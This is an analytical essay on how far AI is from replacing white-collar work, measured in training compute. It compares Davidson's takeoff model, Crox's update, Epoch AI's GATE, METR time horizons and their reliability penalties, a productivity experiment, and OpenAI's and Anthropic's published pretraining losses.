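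They can rule out some low requirements, though. If full automation took 1e30 FLOP and the gap were 2.5 orders of magnitude, as Davidson suggests for that case, current models would be able to do about 60% to 95% of cognitive tasks. Yet none met the standard in Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work. Under the definition of "readily", employers have a year to adapt their workflows. No benchmark allows for this, so tests like this probably understate the share, but they would have to understate it enormously for 1e30 to be right.

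Algorithmic efficiency improving faster than assumed could also explain part of the mismatch. If methods had improved in total by ten times as much as the assumed tripling each year implies, current models would be equivalent to 7e29 to 7e30 FLOP. The upper end would then fall between the 5% and 10% thresholds, with no change to the requirement or the gap.

### Odd results and missing causes

One critic read the model's code and found that raising the compute required for the hardest tasks can lower the compute required for the easiest ones. If the requirement for full automation rises from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, the 20% threshold stays at 1e32. But the 5% threshold falls from 3.7e30 to 3e29, and the "wake-up" in investment comes about two and a half years sooner. This happens because the formula stretches the whole curve whenever the gap widens,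 even though being more pessimistic about the last few tasks is no reason to expect the easiest ones to need less compute.

The critic's alternative sets the lower thresholds as fixed fractions of the 20% threshold. With this change, going from 20% to 100% in the same example takes 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that the two parts of the curve may well be related, since if tasks are bunched together above 20%, we should expect them to be more bunched below it too. That is a reasonable assumption, but the model's users can't easily see or change it.

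The model also implies that, if the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI that can do 20% of the work arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. Davidson presents this as one of the framework's general lessons. The critic replied that it holds only if nothing else changes with the gap. If progress beyond 20% is slow because AI is hard to fit into real workplaces, the same difficulty would probably limit how much AI helps researchers, and with some inputs the model then gives a later date for full automation.

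New kinds of work are another problem, because AI that can do every task people did in 2020 might not be able to do tasks invented later. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that this objection has some force. Davidson suggests treating a new task as a new use of an old one that AI can't yet do, and including future tasks in the requirement. The critic considered this unworkable, because the requirement would then depend on which tasks existed when AI caught up, which is part of what the model is supposed to predict.

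The reviewer who objected to the averaging also questioned the model's assumption that better algorithms multiply compute by a fixed factor at every scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites a comparison in which transformers, the design behind modern language models, gained more from extra compute than older networks did. If that pattern held from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, a fixed factor would understate the benefit about 150-fold. The reviewer also thought that a single new technique, comparable to chain-of-thought reasoning, might take AI rapidly to full automation. Davidson put the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

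Another review, which Davidson encouraged its author to publish, gave five arguments for longer timelines. Only two of them concern the distance itself:

- Data may get worse. AI-written text is spreading across the internet, and copyright lawsuits or bargaining by professional groups could put good material out of reach. The summary of Davidson's framework lists the absence of data from the model among its limitations.
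- Current methods may not generalise well enough for work where errors are costly. The review cited models' failures at long multiplication, abstract visual puzzles and reasoning about cause and effect.

The other three concern speed. Employers may replace people with AI that is cheaper but less productive, which would add less to economic growth and so to investment. Adding researchers may speed up research by less than Davidson assumed, which could delay full automation from 2040 to 2045. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, could set progress back by about 20 months.

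The argument about generalisation has weakened the most because its evidence came from 2023 models, though current models' poor results on whole jobs still support a weaker version of it. The arguments about speed could all be right without full automation requiring any more compute.

### The update from 2040 to 2030

John Crox's update, which produced the 2030 date mentioned earlier, changed two of the model's inputs. In it, Crox warned that the world might be entering "crunch time", the period between society waking up to AI and AI being able to do all economically valuable work.

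Crox first replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, so that effective compute grew about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold as in the original interactive model. This change alone moved the projected date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

Crox then estimated the compute requirement from what AI could already do, instead of from biology. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that their effective compute was about 1e27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute, and Crox used this curve to work up from 2.5% to a requirement of 2e32 FLOP. The model gave a date of 2032 with this change alone and late 2028 with both changes. After considering faster and slower scenarios, Crox settled on a mean of about 2030.

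The 2.5% is mostly a judgment, unlike the new growth rates, which rest on measurements. Its main support was a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In that test, late-2024 models scored about as well on AI research tasks as human researchers who had around four hours. The exact percentage matters much less than the width of the gap. If the true share was 1%, the requirement would be six orders of magnitude above 1e27, or 1e33 FLOP, which is only five times Crox's figure. His conservative scenario combines a share of 1% with a gap of eight orders, which raises the requirement to 1e35 FLOP.

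Current training runs are equivalent to about 8e27 to 8e28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, 3.4 to 4.4 orders of magnitude below Crox's central requirement. If this effective compute grows 12-fold a year, developers would reach the requirement between early 2030 and early 2031, not counting any speedup from AI's own research. His aggressive scenario, in which AI could do all tasks by the end of 2026, now looks wrong.

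Crox's approach is probably better than starting from Cotra's anchors, because his lower end is at least an attempt to describe real AI systems. But he takes all of the distance above that end from Davidson's gap, which the update doesn't test.

### GATE

Epoch AI's automation model, *GATE* (2025), calculates how much investment in AI would be worthwhile, whereas Davidson's model relies on assumptions about when investors will recognise AI's potential. GATE has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates the effect on the economy, which determines how much money is available for the next round of investment.

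In the second part, the share of tasks AI can do depends on the compute used both to train models and to run them. *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast discussion of the model, notes that this step uses S-shaped curves. Automation therefore starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near the end. More compute for running models also lets the economy run more "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub explained that this could speed up growth because an economy can keep building digital workers, just as it builds machines, while the supply of human labour is more or less fixed.

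Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announces an economic model, reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that makes people as well off as possible over time. The planner foresees the value of automating labour and wants it sooner, so most of this spending comes before AI produces much. Even with modest returns to research, the economy gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

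The investment figure shows how much full automation would be worth if everyone were confident that compute would deliver it, not how much investors will spend. With the default inputs, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Real investors don't know how much compute is enough, and an optional version of the model includes that uncertainty, which can limit large early investments. The standard version also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, including physical ones. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that are more useful for general patterns than for exact numbers.

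GATE can't show whether full automation is 4 or 7 orders of magnitude away, because users set the compute requirement. Even in its slowest scenarios, it also assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation.

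## How much measured ability does each tenfold increase in compute buy?

Another way to estimate the compute requirement is to extrapolate from how AI's measured abilities have risen with training compute. A forecaster chooses a measure, fits it to the compute of past models and extends the line to the value that would mark full white-collar replacement. This method doesn't require a comparison with brains or an ideal judge, but the measure has to keep its meaning over a long range, and someone has to decide what value of it amounts to doing a whole job.

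Forecasters most often measure ability by the time horizon, developed by METR, whose tests Crox used for his estimate of AI research tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. This measure is unrelated to the horizon length in Cotra's formula, which describes training.

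### How METR builds a time horizon

METR needs a set of tasks, a human completion time for each one and a record of which models succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the task set that METR used until May 2026. It had 228 tasks related to software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scored each answer.

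About four software engineers typically attempted each task. METR averaged the successful engineers' times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempted the same tasks several times without help, and how long it took didn't matter.

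METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and p is the model's chance of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much its log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so log2(t) = α/β. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate.

GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of them were guesses, and the best models could already do nearly everything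 in the suite.

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

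### Fitting task length to compute

METR plots 50% horizons against release dates. The 2025 LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* instead plotted them against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales. Task length rose with compute to the power 0.694, so ten times the compute was associated with about five times the task length.

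The fit was loose. Differences in compute accounted for 73% of the variation in task length on the logarithmic scale (R² = 0.73). The author was surprised that a model's release date predicted its task length better than its compute did.

The likely reason is that newer models used better methods as well as more compute, and the release date reflects both. The post gives the example of Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. The fivefold gain therefore comes from ten times the compute combined with whatever else improved in the meantime.

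A rough correction for efficiency gains is possible if task length depends only on effective compute. If, as before, training compute grew fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude) and efficiency threefold (0.48), each order of magnitude of physical compute came with about 0.68 orders of efficiency, making 1.68 orders of effective compute. Dividing 0.694 by 1.68 gives 0.41, so a tenfold increase in compute with no change in methods would have lengthened tasks by a factor of only about 2.6.

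One reader of the post pointed out that its data came mainly from leading models, which makes the link between compute and task length look weaker than it is. If developers trained models of many sizes with the same methods, compute would probably predict task length much better, and its effect could be separated from that of methods. The post's author later fitted a line to GPT models alone, which share a developer. The relationship was tighter, with ten times the compute giving 3.2 times the task length, but the fit used only four models.

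The models of 2026 reached a 27-hour horizon with much less compute than the original line predicts. On that line, 1e31 FLOP corresponds to a task of 2.5 months. Those months are apparently counted in round-the-clock hours, so the task would take a person nearly a working year. By the same line, a 27-hour horizon should take about 2e28 FLOP, but current training runs use 1e26 to 1e27, or between a two-hundredth and a twentieth of that. The new tasks differ from the old ones, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

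Another reader had warned that the slope would change once reinforcement learning used as much computing time as pretraining, and that older data would then be of little use for estimating the new one. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year while horizons grew tenfold, each tenfold increase in compute has recently come with a roughly 27-fold increase in task length. That figure is even less a measure of the effect of compute alone, because it includes better training methods and any help that AI gave its developers, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters instead of larger models.

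### From 27 hours to a month or a year

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. The distance from a 27-hour horizon is

distance = log10(target length ÷ 27 hours) ÷ 0.694

A work-month is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours. The base-10 logarithm of 6.2 is 0.79, and dividing that by 0.694 gives 1.1 orders of magnitude more compute. A work-year is 74 times as long as 27 hours, and the same calculation gives 2.7 orders of magnitude. If the starting point is 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP, a model with a work-year horizon would need about 5e28 to 5e29 FLOP.

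These distances are in orders of magnitude of physical compute, and they assume that methods keep improving alongside compute as they did in the 2025 data. Corrected for efficiency, the distances are 1.9 and 4.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. These effective-compute figures are the ones to compare with those from Cotra's or Davidson's methods.

| Basis for the slope | Gain in task length from ten times the compute | Orders of magnitude to a work-month | Orders of magnitude to a work-year |
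|---|---|---|---|
| METR's recent trend, if compute grew fivefold a year | 27 times | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2025 fit, all models | 5 times | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 2025 fit, GPT models only | 3.2 times | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 2025 fit, with efficiency gains removed | 2.6 times | 1.9 | 4.5 |

The trend over time is simpler to extend because doing so requires no assumptions about causes. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a work-month around September 2027 and a work-year around the autumn of 2028. A third reader of the 2025 post made a similar projection using effective compute, with guesses from OpenAI's o3 model, and expected month-long tasks in early 2029. All these dates would move later if growth in compute slowed.

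### The price of reliability

Few employers would hand a month's work to a system that fails half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of 10.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos, a later model, had a smaller proportional drop, from about 16 hours at 50%, by Marcus's account, to about four hours at 80%.

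METR's formula can extend these penalties to 99% success. Going from even odds to 80% success (odds of 4 to 1) takes ln 4 ÷ β halvings of task length, and going from even odds to 99% (odds of 99 to 1) takes ln 99 ÷ β, or 3.3 times as many. Mythos's fourfold penalty at 80% therefore becomes 99-fold at 99%, and Opus 4.5's 10.7-fold penalty becomes about 2,600-fold. A model with a 27-hour horizon at even odds would have a 99% horizon of 16 minutes with Mythos's penalty and less than 40 seconds with Opus 4.5's.

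| Success rate | Work-month, Mythos-like penalty | Work-year, Mythos-like penalty | Work-month, Opus-like penalty | Work-year, Opus-like penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 7.6 |

All distances are in orders of magnitude of compute, calculated with the 2025 slope of 0.694. Requiring 99% reliability adds about three to five orders of magnitude, more than the whole distance from 27 hours to a work-year.

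The 99% row is much less certain than the others. Marcus points out that there are no data at 95% or 99% success, so the figures depend entirely on the shape of the curve. A few faulty tasks in the suite would also lower a model's success rate at every length, so the formula would underestimate the model's reliability. 99% may also be too high a standard for year-long projects, since people often fail at those too.

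When a model attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this figure would be only about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve. A 50% success rate therefore mostly means that the model can do about half the tasks of that length and can't do the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it could do might rely on it for those, but it would seldom succeed at the others if asked to try again.

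### Tidy tasks and real ones

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR's original paper lists several of the differences itself:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgment.
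- None of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents.
- Few of them limit resources in a way that matters.
- Few of them punish a mistake severely.

Each of these probably makes the tasks easier for AI than ordinary work. METR's November update partly addresses the complaint by including tasks that programs can't score, and the results support Witkin. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may be a delay rather than a fixed limit.

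The technology writer Ramez Naam objects more directly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026. He compares benchmark horizons with what happens when AI companies give their own work to AI. At 80% success, he puts the real horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

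For comparison, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, to estimate what METR's tests would have shown. Each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to about five more points on this index. His estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

Part of this difference comes from whose work is timed. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take METR's engineers more than two hours. Removing the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold discrepancy. But the expert's time is the relevant one for replacement, because the employee AI would replace already knows the field.

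Naam also argues that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, a claim that can be checked against figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

If the tasks in each range are typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, METR's formula can convert these percentages into horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, the same as Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI. Two ranges are just enough to fit the curve, leaving no data to check the fit. Still, the result suggests that Naam is right about reliable work, and that progress at a 50% success rate has been only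 somewhat slower than on METR's tests. Researchers may also be giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Starting from these horizons instead of METR's adds one and a half to three orders of magnitude:

| Starting horizon | Orders of magnitude to a work-month | Orders of magnitude to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tests, 50% success) | 1.1 | 2.7 |
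| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's research, 50%) | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research, 80%) | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 9 minutes (Google, 80%) | 4.4 | 5.9 |

The success of OpenAI's agents depended heavily on the kind of task as well as its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Full replacement depends on the weakest areas, which an average over all kinds of work doesn't show.

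A time horizon also leaves out cost. METR has proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, to capture the budget at which a person and an AI agent would produce equal improvements. The agent produces more than the person on any smaller budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The human costs are very uncertain, but the results fit what METR had seen elsewhere, that agents are cheaper on small problems and people are cheaper on large ones.

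### A scale with uneven steps

Extending a trend line also assumes that equal steps along it represent equal gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but an extra point on a benchmark may reflect a small improvement in one part of the scale and a huge one in another. If so, a benchmark can show which model is better but not by how much.

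Measuring ability in hours seems to have this problem too. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for 26 AI models and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length over most of the range, but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

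METR's published horizons are less distorted than this suggests. Its formula draws a straight line through the flat stretch, and the results almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of each model's underlying ability. The published figures may be a better measure of ability than of task length. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate above the current limit of about 30 hours. If it rose twice as fast, the 2.7 orders of magnitude to a work-year would become 5.4, and if it rose half as fast, 1.3.

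Lewis's argument is a weaker objection to measuring distance in compute than to a claim such as "AI ability is growing exponentially", because FLOP have equal intervals. If we knew how much compute it took to produce a model that could do the work, it wouldn't matter whether the abilities along the way were evenly spaced. But we don't know, and any extrapolation to that point assumes that compute converts into ability at a fixed rate.

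Outside software, tasks that take humans longer may not even be harder for AI. METR found that the time humans need was a poor predictor of AI's success on tasks about understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For full white-collar replacement, this is probably the most serious objection to using time horizons, because a model could have a very long horizon in programming and still fail at short tasks in an insurance office.

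### What compute does for people who use AI

The most direct evidence on other office work comes from an experiment that Yale economist Ali Merali reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform. He gave them tasks typical of their professions, such as revising a report on a company's expansion, analysing the results of a marketing test or making presentation slides. He randomly assigned each person to work without AI or with one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages.

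The average task took about 26 minutes and paid $15. The pay doubled if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7. Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81%, because people finished sooner. The average grade also rose, from 3.32 to 3.91.

Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, and a tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%. To estimate how much of the yearly gain came from compute, Merali scaled the effect of a tenfold increase to compute's actual growth of about sixfold a year. This accounted for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points, and he attributed the other 3.5 to better algorithms. The paper gives compute's share as 56% in one place and 58% in another.

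This split is weak evidence. The p-value for the effect of compute was about 0.31, so a result at least that large would occur about 31% of the time even if compute made no difference. The estimate also seems open to the same confounding as the LessWrong regression, since it comes from fitting task time to compute without controlling for release date. If the larger models in the experiment also tended to be newer, some of the effect attributed to compute is due to algorithms.

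The gains were much smaller on tasks that Merali calls agentic, which involve several steps with outside tools, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it to someone. AI raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on agentic tasks, compared with $1.58 on other tasks. A year of model progress cut the time for agentic tasks by 4.8%, compared with 10.7% for the rest. Neither agentic figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The participants used the models through a text chat with little access to tools, so the experiment understates what current agents can do.

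If each tenfold increase in compute kept cutting the time per task by 6%, halving that time would take about 11 such increases. This is a poor guide to the compute needed to replace workers, because the experiment measured people working with AI. They still had to read the model's answers, decide what to use and write up the result, and a better model doesn't make them read faster.

Merali also had experts grade what the models produced alone on the non-agentic tasks. Their average grade rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a statistically significant trend. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. People who used AI averaged about 4.35 regardless of the model, so those using the strongest models submitted worse work than those models produced alone. At 0.51 points per tenfold increase, models would go from 6 to a perfect 7 with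 about 100 times as much compute.

The same experiment gives 11 orders of magnitude by one measure and two by another. Neither is an estimate for full white-collar replacement, since a perfect grade on a 26-minute task leaves most of a job untested. But the comparison suggests that productivity studies of assisted workers can make AI seem further from replacing those workers than it is.

### How long a task is a whole job?

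To turn a time horizon into a capability distance, a forecaster has to decide what task length corresponds to a job. One could argue for a few days, because most employees work through a series of fairly short assignments, with a manager or client checking the results. A system that could do each assignment could in principle do them all. On that view, a 27-hour horizon is already long enough, and the remaining gaps are reliability and range.

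One could also argue for a year or more. Marcus notes that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. An employee remembers why a client rejected an earlier proposal and which colleague to ask about the accounts. A benchmark task that supplies all the necessary information in its instructions doesn't test this kind of memory.

The evidence so far counts against the shortest answers. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon on that kind of work should complete more than half of them. Mythos had reached about 16 hours on METR's software tasks by May 2026, yet the best score on the index in July was 16.1%. Either horizons are much shorter outside software or clients' standards are much higher than an automatic scorer's, and both are probably true.

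Dividing a long project into parts helps only if someone catches the mistakes. Suppose a year of work consists of 200 ten-hour pieces, all of which have to be right. A system that gets each piece right 99% of the time would finish the project without an error in about 13% of attempts. If it could find and redo its faulty pieces, a ten-hour horizon might be enough for the whole year. The task length that corresponds to a job therefore depends on how well AI can check its own work, which a time horizon doesn't measure separately.

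Nobody has tested the longer task lengths directly, because it would be slow and expensive. METR usually times about four people on each task. At the $150 an hour it assumed for the expenditure horizon, timing four people on a single work-year task would cost $1.2 million, and a useful benchmark would need dozens of such tasks. The timing would also take a year, during which horizons would grow about tenfold if the current trend continued.

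## Can a base model's prediction error show how near the milestone is?

The reliability of a time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, and those tasks become too long to test as models improve. The fifth way of estimating the requirement avoids this problem by using pretraining loss, which can be measured with only some text the model hasn't seen. A forecaster could find the loss at which the necessary abilities should appear, then use a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach it.

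AI companies closely guarded their loss figures until late 2026, so outsiders had little data. OpenAI published its figures that November as part of a proposal for shared limits on AI development, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own in December.

### The case for loss as a general measure

Jakub Pachocki argues in OpenAI's post that pretraining produces a model's general abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring out abilities the model already has. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. The better a model predicts text, the less space a program needs to store it. If the published losses use natural logarithms, dividing them by 0.693 gives the number of bits needed per token, which is about 1.3 at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and 1.1 at a loss of 0.76.

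He also points out that benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. GPT-4 scored near the maximum on the tests researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it would make little sense to give those two models most of today's tests. Loss can cover a much longer period, but it can have the same problem. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, so the published curve starts with GPT-3.5.

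| Loss on OpenAI's code | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | Model | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Not named | Solving long-open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | None yet | Unknown |

The last row is blank because Pachocki expects important new abilities in that window but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point.

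The values in the table are also less exact than they look. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the major results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The ability could have appeared at any loss between that value and the previous model's. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts it shows that lower loss caused the jump, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

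### Why loss fell faster in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. They plotted the losses by release date and fitted two connected straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the newer rate and just over three years at the older one.

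Standard scaling laws predict the opposite pattern. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Suppose the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, an invented figure. A model with a loss of 0.9 then has a reducible loss of 0.4. Ten times the compute would lower its loss by 0.12, the next tenfold increase by 0.08, and the one after that by 0.06. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the loss should fall by less each year.

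The same law can show how quickly effective compute must have grown to produce the observed falls:

orders of magnitude a year = yearly fall in loss ÷ (reducible loss × 0.154 × 2.303)

The 2.303 converts natural logarithms to base 10. If we take 0.89 as a typical loss in the slow period and 0.81 in the fast one, and keep the floor at 0.5, the calculation is:

- Before February 2026: 0.022 ÷ (0.39 × 0.355) = 0.16 orders of magnitude, or growth of about 1.4-fold a year.
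- After February 2026: 0.156 ÷ (0.31 × 0.355) = 1.4 orders of magnitude, or growth of about 26-fold a year.

For comparison, fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency would together give 15-fold growth a year. The recent figure is somewhat above that, and the earlier one is far below it. With a floor of 0.3, the earlier figure is 1.3-fold and the recent one is 7-fold. With a floor of 0.6, they are 1.6-fold and about 120-fold. In every case the earlier figure differs from 15-fold by a larger factor than the recent one does, so the slow growth needs at least as much explanation as the recent speed-up.

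The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud in much the same way. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, and GPT-6.2 Astra or a related internal model seems to have followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one larger run. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

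Public evidence from those years fits the catch-up explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that ever larger pretraining runs were no longer yielding enough for companies, and the disappointment when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took only 1.7 times as much compute to train as GPT-4o, and that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5.

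Pachocki gives a similar explanation in a footnote to OpenAI's post. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The cause matters for predicting dates, because a catch-up ends once the delayed gains are used up, whereas help from AI could increase as models improve.

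Part of the bend could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the figures for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokens were 10% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.82 on GPT-4's scale. There would then have been considerably more progress in the slow period than the figures show, and the true acceleration would be less than sevenfold. The tokenizer change happened in 2024, though, so it can't explain the bend in 2026.

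The fit also has fewer independent observations than it has models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within 0.002 of one another, which suggests that they share a base model or have nearly the same one. Several products built on one base model form a flat line on the chart, even if researchers are making progress that will only appear in the next large training run.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

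Jared Kaplan's reply compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index with item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Epoch AI's public index. For example, o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147 on the public one.

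The table uses the figures in IT之家's report on Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

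o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no difference in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which changes what a model does without changing its pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, so ranking by loss alone would put it first, but it scores 12 points lower.

thezvi notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, the best models' time horizons on METR's tests rose from about four minutes to nearly five hours. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who measured progress only by OpenAI's loss would have missed nearly all of that increase.

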